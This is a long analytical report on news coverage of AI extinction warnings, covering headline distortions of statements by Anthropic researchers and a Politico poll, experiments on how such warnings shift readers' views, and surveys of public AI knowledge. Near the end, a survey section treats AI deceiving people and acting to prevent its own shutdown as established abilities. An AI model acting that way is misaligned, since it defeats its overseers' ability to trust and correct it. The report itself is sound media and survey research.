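Researchers who analyse AI news coverage usually code whole articles, but many people see only the headline. At most large news organisations an editor writes the headline, and the reporter may not see it until the story is published. It has to fit a column in print, or about 60 characters online before search engines cut it off, and give people a reason to open the article. The same article may have other headlines on the home page and on social media. Small outlets often let the reporter write the headline, and some now use software. News Radio 830 KHVH's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026) is tagged "ai-assisted", though it is unclear whether software wrote the headline or only helped with the text.

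In an early study published in 2023, Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins analysed 671 headlines about ChatGPT and artificial intelligence that British newspapers ran between January and May of that year. They found that warnings of danger were a leading theme. They didn't study the articles, so their results can't show whether the editors had exaggerated.

### Headlines tested for clicks

Some websites test their headlines on readers. Upworthy, an American site that became famous for clickbait in the early 2010s, commonly asked its editors for 25 headlines per story and tested the most promising. According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, Upworthy showed each version to a small share of visitors, counted the clicks and then switched to the winner. Upworthy meant to assign the versions at random, so each test was a small experiment. It later gave the records to researchers.

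Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used these records in *Negativity drives online news consumption* to test whether negative words attract readers. They registered their predictions before receiving the main data. After filtering, they had 12,448 tests from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines written for the same story, so differences between stories could not explain the result. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1 percent.

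Those percentages are relative to a low click rate. The average headline got clicks on 1.39 percent of its views, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42 percent, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 views. In one test, four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons each contained one negative word, but their click rates ranged from 0.66 to 1.10 percent, so something other than the number of negative words must explain the difference.

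Robertson and colleagues' result for fear is the most relevant to stories about extinction. They expected words associated with fear to attract clicks, but such words slightly reduced them. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. Fear may do more to make people share a story, which others can see, than to make them open it, which is private. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) is consistent with that explanation, though its finding concerns negative stories in general. An editor who puts "kill all humans" in a headline may therefore be wrong to expect more clicks. But Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, so its visitors may have disliked frightening headlines more than most readers do.

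Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the main result from the same data, then used two language models to assess the meaning of each headline instead of counting words. Negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive ones no longer attracted fewer. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, also used Upworthy's records and found that negative emotion words and greater length both increased clicks.

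Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the records, reported that 22 percent of the tests might not have assigned visitors to headlines at random, probably because of a problem with stored copies of pages. Both teams repeated their analyses without those tests and got nearly identical results. Still, all this evidence comes from one unusual website more than ten years ago, and it covers how many people clicked on a headline, not whether the headline was accurate.

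### What people take from a headline

Many people share a headline without opening the article. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020, and found that people had shared about 75 percent of the links without clicking on them. Political content that was extreme or matched the user's own views got more of these shares. Some of these people may have read the article elsewhere, such as on a newspaper's own site. The data covered only Facebook, but the researchers expected other platforms to be similar, according to Penn State, where Sundar works.

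In a more recent experiment, participants also rarely opened the article behind a headline. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026), they judged whether headlines were true, learned the answer and could then open the original article. They opened it for 9 percent of the true stories and 7 percent of the false ones. Already knowing the answer probably gave them less reason to click.

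A headline can also affect people who read the whole article. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that were accurate but stressed a secondary point. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2 percent in a year after falling by 10 percent over a decade. Some participants saw a headline about the rise, and others saw one about the decline. Such misleading headlines affected what people remembered and inferred, even though the articles contained the correct information. Ecker and colleagues thought that readers interpret the details in light of the headline and then struggle to correct their first impression.

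In a second experiment, 47 students read invented crime reports with a photograph of someone involved, such as the victim or the culprit. The headline sometimes referred to someone other than the person pictured. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, students generally felt more positive about the "good guys", but the headline still influenced their feelings about the person in the photograph.

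Some changes of wording don't have this effect. *Combatting rumors around the French election* (2023) tested fact-checking articles on 217 people, with headlines that either asked whether a rumour was true or denied it. The two groups remembered the articles equally well. Both kinds of headline directed readers to the article's main subject, unlike Ecker and colleagues' misleading headlines, which directed them away from it.

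### Two warnings that became one

On the night Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he and Evan Hubinger made separate claims about extinction that are easy to confuse.

| | Coxon | Hubinger |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief it is | "The people building AI" | His own: "I personally think" |
| Probability | None, only "could" | More than 10 percent |
| Deadline | "By the end of the decade", or about 2030 | "Within the next decade", or September 2036 |
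| Source of the danger | AI systems that will "soon" be superhuman | Superintelligence that arises from AI improving itself |

Hubinger named the source of the danger in a follow-up post, which Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes in its last paragraphs.

Axios used the headline "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans", which omits the probability and both dates. The article's first sentence reported that three researchers were warning that AI could destroy humanity "this decade", but only Coxon had given that timeframe. Hubinger had given ten years, and Samuel Marks, the third researcher, had written "the next few years".

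Forlini's headline in Fortune got the date right but, like NDTV's, left out that Coxon was describing what AI's builders believe. The omission does not misrepresent Coxon's own fears much, since he plainly shares the builders' fears, but it removes the part of his claim that he was best placed to know.

*Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’* (Williamson, 2026), from the British site Novara Media, changed Coxon's deadline from "by the end of the decade", about four years away, to ten years, and put the altered wording in quotation marks. HotHardware's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) made the same change with a date, attributing Hubinger's ten years to Coxon. Both headlines made Coxon's warning less urgent, so carelessness is a better explanation than a wish to frighten people. KHVH's editors, or their software,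 made the opposite error by changing Hubinger's ten years to "Soon".

The headline that merged the two men's claims most thoroughly appeared on a small site, Auton AI News. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attaches Coxon's name and date to Hubinger's number and drops Hubinger's "more than". Neither man had made the resulting claim. The summary directly below the headline attributes each statement to the right person, so the mistake can't have come from ignorance of the facts. The headline also makes the danger look much greater. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over ten years would be about 1 percent a year, but 10 percent by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4 percent a year.

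The British weekly Eastern Eye made the claim sound more certain. Hubinger had written only "believe" and "think", but Eastern Eye's headline was about why companies are "unable to do anything despite knowing" that AI could kill all humans within the next decade.

Many headlines were better. Maxwell's (2026) headline for the San Francisco site SFist, which began *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also gave the ten-year timeframe and omitted only "more than". Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the number and the timeframe, and mentioned the departing employee in a second clause. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also attributed the estimate to the safety lead and the resignation to his colleague. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026)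 left out extinction and used Coxon's accusation about the companies' conduct instead.

None of these headlines, good or bad, includes the condition from Hubinger's follow-up post, that present models pose little risk.

### How 63 percent became "terrified"

A week later, headlines altered the results of a poll. Public First, a London research company, asked 2,064 American adults in an online poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September how great the risk was that advanced AI would one day destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called this "almost certain", 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22 percent thought the risk very small or nonexistent.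 The remaining 15 percent presumably did not know.

Politico itself added up the first three answers. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes its summary: "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day." The sum is correct, but the summary replaces "moderate" with "could", which also covers people who see only a very small risk. The share who think it possible is therefore probably above 63 percent, though the share who think it a serious danger may be well below that.

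Common Dreams then changed "say" to "fear" in its headline, and two days later Landymore's headline in Futurism described a majority of Americans as "terrified". The answers measure how large people think the risk is, but reveal little about how they feel. Many people would call the risk of a car accident moderate and still drive to work without being terrified. Only 37 percent chose "significant" or "almost certain", so the majority depends on counting people who chose "moderate".

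The same answers could support the opposite headline. 37 percent of respondents called the risk significant or almost certain, so 63 percent did not. "63% of Americans Don't See a Major Risk of AI Extinction" would be as accurate as Politico's version. It would also be as misleading, because it groups people who were undecided with people who weren't worried.

Adding up the answers also hid where the two parties' voters differed. Seventy percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. The separate answers in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) show that 17 percent of each group chose "almost certain", while 29 percent of Harris voters and 27 percent of Trump voters chose "moderate". Nearly all the difference came from "significant", which 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters chose.

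Foreign newspapers simplified the results further. In Russia, the headline of Kommersant's *Politico* said that 63 percent of Americans believed in the likelihood of an AI apocalypse. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported that 70 percent of Harris voters rated the risk as moderate, but that figure also included everyone who rated it higher. Its headline, *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* ("Americans think AI could one day destroy humanity"), did not indicate that some disagree. By contrast, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* kept the words "at least" and "moderate risk" when it reported the 63 percent.

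About half of the poll's respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent called the warnings marketing. Landymore concluded that the public was "by and large" accepting what AI leaders say. That goes too far, because about half is not most people, and someone can think Dario Amodei is sincere but wrong. On policy, 48 percent wanted to pause development because AI was already good enough, and 31 percent wanted to continue because of the possible benefits.

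### Changes to check for

These examples suggest five ways a headline can change a statement, which readers can look for by comparing the headline with the original. Researchers have tested some of these changes, mostly on other subjects.

In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from reports on climate change and say what probability they thought phrases such as "very likely" expressed. The answers varied widely and often differed from the official meanings, even when the volunteers could look those up. "Could" is even vaguer, since it fits any probability above zero.

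In four experiments on science news in 2017, Rachel Adams and colleagues asked participants to rate how strongly headlines claimed that one thing caused another. Participants rated "might cause" as a weaker claim than "can cause", and "can cause" as weaker than a flat statement that something "makes" or "increases" something else. Readers therefore notice these words when asked to judge a headline, but they may pay less attention to them when scrolling past one about human extinction.

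| Change | Example | Evidence that it affects readers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost probability | "AI could kill all humans" (Axios) | Indirect, from research on climate reports |
| Lost condition | No mention that present models pose little risk | Fairly good, because Ecker and colleagues tested headlines that drew attention away from an article's main point |
| Merged speakers | Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and date (Chen) | None known, but plausible |
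| "Could" read as "will" | Companies "knowing" the danger (Eastern Eye) | Mixed, because readers can tell hedged claims from flat ones when asked |
| Summed answers | "63% of Americans" | None known, but plausible |

Researchers could cheaply test the two changes that lack evidence. For merged speakers, they could show one group Chen's headline and another a correct one, have both read the same article, and then ask who predicted what, and by when. For the poll, they could show people either "63% fear" or the full breakdown, then ask them to guess how many Americans think extinction is almost certain.

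### Whether a short headline can be accurate

A headline has room for about ten words and must leave something out, but the headlines about Hubinger show that length was seldom the problem. Leong's headline and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* both have 73 characters, but the CBS headline gives the right speaker and the full probability. The first sentence of the CBS article adds the ten-year timeframe.

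A headline can even include the condition in that space. "Anthropic Scientist: Over 10% Risk Future AI Kills All Humans By 2036" has 69 characters. It identifies the speaker's role correctly and keeps the number and the date. The word "future" makes clear that the danger does not come from today's models. "Kills" is acceptable because the percentage already expresses the uncertainty. The headline leaves out Coxon's resignation, which a second headline or the first paragraph could report.

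Axios had less room, with only 48 characters in its headline. "Anthropic safety lead: 10%+ risk AI kills us all" is the same length and restores the probability, but leaves no room for the date and the condition. An editor with so little space has to choose what to include, and can put the rest in the first sentence. For the poll, "Most See at Least Moderate AI Extinction Risk" is four characters shorter than Landymore's headline. It omits that the respondents were American, but that is a much smaller loss than replacing "moderate" with "terrified".

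The Upworthy tests give editors little reason to worry that careful headlines attract fewer readers. In those tests, longer headlines got more clicks, headlines with words expressing fear got slightly fewer, and a negative word added about 32 clicks per 100,000 views. The tests didn't compare "could" with "more than 10 percent", but a news site that already tests its headlines could make that comparison with its next story about extinction.

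## Experiments on how warnings change readers' views

Researchers study how warnings about AI affect people's beliefs by showing them a warning and then asking them questions. Click rates can't measure this because they only record which headlines people open. Much of this research addresses a dispute over whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does.

### The distraction argument

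Critics often say that extinction warnings distract from present harms such as biased software, misinformation and lost jobs (the distraction argument). *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

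Swoboda and colleagues formally set out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The first premise is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies frame that debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. They questioned both premises, arguing, for example, that more investment could pay for work on both present and future problems.

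These premises are about companies and politicians. A simpler version of the argument is about individuals, who supposedly can worry about only so much. If that is right, reading about extinction should make people rate present harms as less serious. But the opposite could also happen, because a frightening story might make readers warier of AI in general.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the prediction on 10,800 people recruited through the survey site Prolific. They ran three studies in 2024 with different participants: one in February with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans.

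Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to see five headlines about extinction, five about present harms, five about AI's benefits, or none, with each headline followed by the opening text of its story. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing catastrophes, present harms and benefits. They also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

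The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved average ratings, compared with seeing no headlines.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
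| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because 69 tests would produce three or four "significant" results by chance at the usual 5 percent level even if headlines had no effect. Only the two figures for catastrophe and February's rise of 0.18 for present harms were still clearly significant after this correction. The extinction headlines therefore made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing present harms too.

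One result from May supports the distraction argument. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed the threshold for statistical significance after the correction. The June study didn't find the same drop. Its published figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible. Differences between the studies might also matter. Half the May participants were British, and everyone in the May study rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while the June participants rated them all.

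The rise in concern about catastrophe is also ambiguous, because the capability question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" an outcome, which mixes what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after February and added the separate questions about likelihood and impact. Readers who gave higher capability ratings may have learned that experts consider a catastrophe possible, without coming to expect one themselves.

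Participants in the June study rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms, regardless of what they had read. They also rated the impact of the two about the same, which is odd if they were comparing human extinction with biased software. Perhaps they used the top of the scale for anything they thought was very bad.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That is a fair conclusion about readers, who can worry about extinction and bias at the same time. But critics also worry about institutions such as newspapers and foundations, which have to divide limited reporting time and money between the two.

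Suppose a newspaper publishes ten AI stories a week and switches four of them from present harms to extinction. Its readers may stay just as worried about biased software for a while, but they will hear of fewer new cases and may eventually think about it less. An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's can't detect this because both the treatment and control groups see the same news coverage outside the experiment, so any effect of the missing stories is the same for both.

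The evidence from institutions in 2023, when the warnings first became prominent, is ambiguous. Three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Nobody knows how the summit, the order or the grant would have differed without the warnings.

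Researchers could better test the distraction argument in newsrooms by studying the surge of September 2026. They could compare the number of stories about present harms that each outlet published in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation with its usual number. If the number fell at outlets that covered Coxon heavily, but not at those that ignored him, that would support the distraction argument. If stories about present harms and stories about existential risk both increased, the warnings probably brought more attention to AI as a whole.

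### How to read a difference on a seven-point scale

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that read different articles about existential risk from AI. One article stressed fear, one stressed hopeful efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. Participants rated the risk from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high").

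The fearful article raised ratings most. Nine percent of its readers chose 7, the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, but most of its readers still chose a lower rating.

Suppose the average was 4.0 in the control group and 4.4 among readers of a warning. The difference could mean that 40 readers in 100 moved up by one point, or that 10 jumped from 3 to 7 while the other 90 didn't move. Which one happened would matter a lot to a campaigner, since 10 newly alarmed people may do more than 40 slightly warier ones. The average is the same in both cases, so researchers should also publish how many people chose each answer.

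The 0.4 shift can then be compared with how much people disagree anyway. If the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of answers, is 1.6 in both groups, the warning moved the average by a quarter of a standard deviation. If the answers also roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the warning would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 57 times in 100, counting ties as half, compared with 50 times if the warning had no effect.

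The result is also uncertain because it depends on who happened to take part. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.26, so the true difference probably lies between 0.14 and 0.66. With 50 in each group, the margin would be about 0.63, and a difference of 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

Finally, the same one-point move on this scale can reflect different changes in estimated probability. One person who moves from 4 to 5 may have gone from a 1 percent chance of extinction to 2 percent, and another from 10 percent to 30. The same caution applies to Hoes and Gilardi's 0.28 on a five-point scale. It is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one step, which is a real shift but much less than a complete change of mind.

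In Roniger's dissertation, all three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences among the three could be due to chance. The fearful article increased support the most for a six-month pause in development, even though readers found it less credible. Roniger warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. In a reply to a reader, Roniger acknowledged that the articles differed in more than emotional tone, so fear may not explain all of the difference in their effects.

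### Messages that people find compelling

Raising someone's estimate of a risk is different from getting them to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages would move Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want the public to demand laws against AI's dangers, including extinction.

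An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The 1,063 respondents each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigners should start with harms people can relate to their own lives, then use the resulting pressure to win laws that also reduce catastrophic risks.

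People who fear extinction have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, so the result isn't plainly self-serving. But the Seismic Foundation had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey of five countries, and the test supported that strategy. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One poor message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and weak wording could have done the same for existential risk.

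The method measures only relative appeal, so some theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. It also doesn't measure action, since nobody in the test had to sign anything. In the campaigners' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

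Another poll gives a reason to doubt that arguments people rate as "compelling" make them more worried about AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (AI Impacts, 2024) reports informal surveys in which about 570 Americans gave a p(doom), read one of eleven arguments and then gave a p(doom) again. One was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their p(doom). Some of them apparently rated whether the argument was good, not whether it made AI seem dangerous.

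In the main AI Impacts survey, 20 percent of participants raised their p(doom), 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percent. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. Those numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a warning may have a very different effect when readers see a reply next to it, as they often do on social media.

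Trippenbach and colleagues attributed the weakness of extinction messages partly to people's reluctance to think about their own deaths, but acknowledged having no direct evidence of this for AI. The spread of Coxon's thread ten months later is evidence against the idea that people simply avoid such messages. It is weaker evidence about whether the messages move people to act, since looking at a post takes far less effort than writing to a senator.

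### Surveys before and after a warning

Some researchers question the same people twice instead of using a control group. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. The audience asked questions at the end.

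About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Those 89 estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent. Respondents chose from seven bands, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each, so moving from the 40–60 band to the 60–80 band counted as a 20-point rise.

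The effect depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but this group was too small to show a pattern.

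The audience was unusual because people had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study also had no control group, so the effect of the arguments can't be separated from other influences, such as a wish to agree with the speaker. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left unimpressed, the results would make the audience look easier to persuade than it was. Soares also co-wrote the paper testing his own talk, although he and Kestin acknowledged the self-selection and the social pressure.

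The organisers could easily improve the design by randomly choosing half the audience to answer only before the talk and having the other half answer only afterwards. The two halves should start with similar views, and nobody would see the question twice and realise that the organisers hoped for a different answer. Some people would still want to please the speaker, so a follow-up by email a month later would also help.

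The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make the public aware of existential risks, ran earlier tests with news items and videos. *Paper Summary* (Otto, March 2023) describes research by Alexia Georgiadis on American and Dutch audiences. Georgiadis concluded that mass media items could raise awareness of existential risk from AI, and found that people generally trusted mainstream channels more than YouTube channels. A follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, compared articles and videos using ratings from 0 to 10 that people gave before and after seeing them.

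Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* explains that the group measures awareness by asking people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts them as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers. This avoids suggesting AI to them. But when people answer minutes after watching a video about AI, their answers may reflect whether they remember the video more than whether they believe it.

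The recruits may also differ from the public. A commenter on the research summary warned that people on Prolific tend to be liberal and well educated, and that 74 percent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi used the same site but balanced their samples for ideology and gender. The Observatory's early work is still useful as history because Georgiadis tested people before the May 2023 extinction statement made the idea familiar.

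### Experiments that nobody seems to have published

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. Only 12.4 percent used survey experiments, and AGI was almost absent from the research. Two important experiments appear to be missing.

Nobody seems to have shown the public the same warning about extinction under different speakers' names. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came fairly close by randomly assigning AI experts to read one of four texts. The texts were by Stuart Russell, a leading academic; Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems; Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI; and a WIRED reporter who didn't mention AGI or existential risk. But the texts also differed in argument and style, so either of these, or the author's name, could explain a difference in readers' reactions.

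A cleaner experiment would vary only the speaker, attributing the same sentence, such as "there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade", to a chief executive, a professor or a researcher who has just resigned. If readers see executives' warnings as marketing, the executive should persuade them least. The number must stay the same because an authority who gives a low one can reassure people. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising p(doom). One commenter pointed out that the argument cited a typical expert estimate of around 5 percent, while participants' average was 24 percent.

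No one appears to have published a 2026 experiment using real headlines about extinction. The closest study is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested Americans between January and May. In one part, 97 people read unedited excerpts from three published articles on AI's catastrophic risks and major harms. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. There was no clear evidence that they had become more afraid of losing control of AI.

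Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions before and after, so a change in the answers could partly reflect the new questions. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because they asked the same question both times.

In Hou and colleagues' main experiment, which used randomised comparisons, another 718 people read explanatory articles with or without language that describes AI as if it were human, such as a model that "thinks" and "makes decisions". The wording made little or no difference to their views. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to a text's content than to its style. If so, a headline that leaves out a probability may do more harm than one that uses a lurid verb, but they didn't test headlines.

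### Limits the experiments share

Participants in these experiments usually see warnings in a single sitting, but people who followed the news in September 2026 saw dozens over several weeks. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or people might get used to the warnings and stop reacting.

Some participants also had an unusually strong reason to read carefully, because Hou and colleagues paid them $16.50 and left out anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

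Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated how capable AI is of causing catastrophe right after seeing five alarming headlines. Asking them again a month later would show how much of the rise in their ratings lasted, but some would have dropped out, and the rest would have seen other news.

Respondents may also guess the study's purpose. Someone who reads three articles about catastrophe and is then asked about it can easily tell what the researcher is looking for. A control group doesn't solve this, because its members don't get that hint. Researchers can reduce the problem by putting the warning among unrelated stories, or by asking the important questions a few days later in what looks like a separate survey.

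Control groups have already seen the news, and this is now the hardest limitation to avoid. Axios pointed out that some of AI's most influential figures had been giving warnings like Evan Hubinger's for years. An experiment in late 2026 would therefore compare people who have heard such warnings with people who have heard one more. In the Harvard survey, newcomers' views moved four times as far as those of people who knew the subject well, which suggests that prior exposure could matter a lot. A small difference between the groups in a new experiment could mean that warnings have little effect, or that most of the effect happened before the experiment began.

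## What the public knows about advanced AI

How people interpret a warning about AI depends partly on what they already know, as the Harvard survey suggested. But surveys of public knowledge often combine four things: having heard of AI, feeling informed about it, answering factual questions correctly, and having a workable understanding of how it behaves.

Two people who tell a pollster that they have heard of AI can understand it differently. Suppose Maria knows that LLM stands for "large language model", the kind of system behind ChatGPT, but believes that ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database. Tom has never heard the term, but he checks what chatbots tell him because he has noticed that they sometimes invent book titles. Tom's understanding is more useful, even though Maria would do better on a vocabulary test.

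### From hearing about AI to getting the answers right

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 96 percent had heard or read at least a little about AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, published in June 2026). Forty-eight percent had heard a lot, up from 26 percent in 2022. Pew changed the question slightly in 2026, but nearly all of the rise came before the change.

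Pew Research Center (2026) found that 30 percent of people aged 65 and over had heard nothing at all about chatbots. Evening television news has a mostly older audience, so when ABC and NBC led with fears about AI that September, some of the viewers who heard that AI could kill them may not have known what a chatbot was.

Feeling informed is less common. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 45 percent of people said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI, compared with 47 percent in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, so wider use did not make people feel better informed. Perhaps AI changed as fast as people gained experience with it, since a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. People did become more willing to judge the industry. The share who said they didn't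 know enough to say whether those leading AI development represented their interests fell from 54 to 46 percent.

In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August poll, 62 percent of respondents said they understood what AI is "a great deal" or "a fair amount", 15 points more than Quinnipiac had found four months earlier. Neither figure is the true share of informed Americans, and the wording probably explains much of the difference between them. YouGov's "a fair amount" is a more modest claim than Quinnipiac's "a good amount", and understanding what AI is sounds easier than knowing about it.

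Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey on the Future of Life Institute's website, tested 2,000 adults on whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it later or never would. Twenty-four percent gave at least 12 correct answers, 61 percent gave 8 to 11, and 15 percent gave fewer than 8. Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate languages, and that it could not run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

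The middle group's result is less impressive than it looks. If the scoring counted only whether people correctly said that AI could or couldn't yet do each thing, someone tossing a coin would average 8 out of 16, enough to be placed in that group.

Bryson Gillette also found that high scorers took the risks of advanced AI more seriously. But people got two points for believing that AI can deceive them and resist shutdown, which are themselves reasons to worry. So this doesn't show that knowing more about AI in general makes people more worried. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the view that knowing more should make people more worried.

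The last kind of test is vocabulary. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what LLM stands for, 34 percent answered correctly and 48 percent weren't sure. Daily users of AI did only a little better, at 41 percent. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz pointed out to YouGov that people can use an LLM and understand its purpose without knowing what the letters stand for. YouGov's write-up also contains an error like those in the headlines about extinction. A subheading states that more than four in five Americans use AI every day, but the text below it shows that 81 percent had ever used it and 18 percent used it daily.

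Age affects these measures in different ways.

| Measure | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard a lot about chatbots (Pew) | 66% of those aged 18–29 | 20% of those 65 and over |
| Say they understand what AI is at least "a fair amount" (YouGov, 2025) | 80% of those aged 18–29 | 48% of those 65 and over |
| Know what LLM stands for (YouGov, 2026) | 60% of Generation Z | 18% of baby boomers |
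| Quiz on what AI can do (Bryson Gillette) | Ages 18–34 made up 36% of the bottom group | Ages 55 and over made up 47% of the top group |

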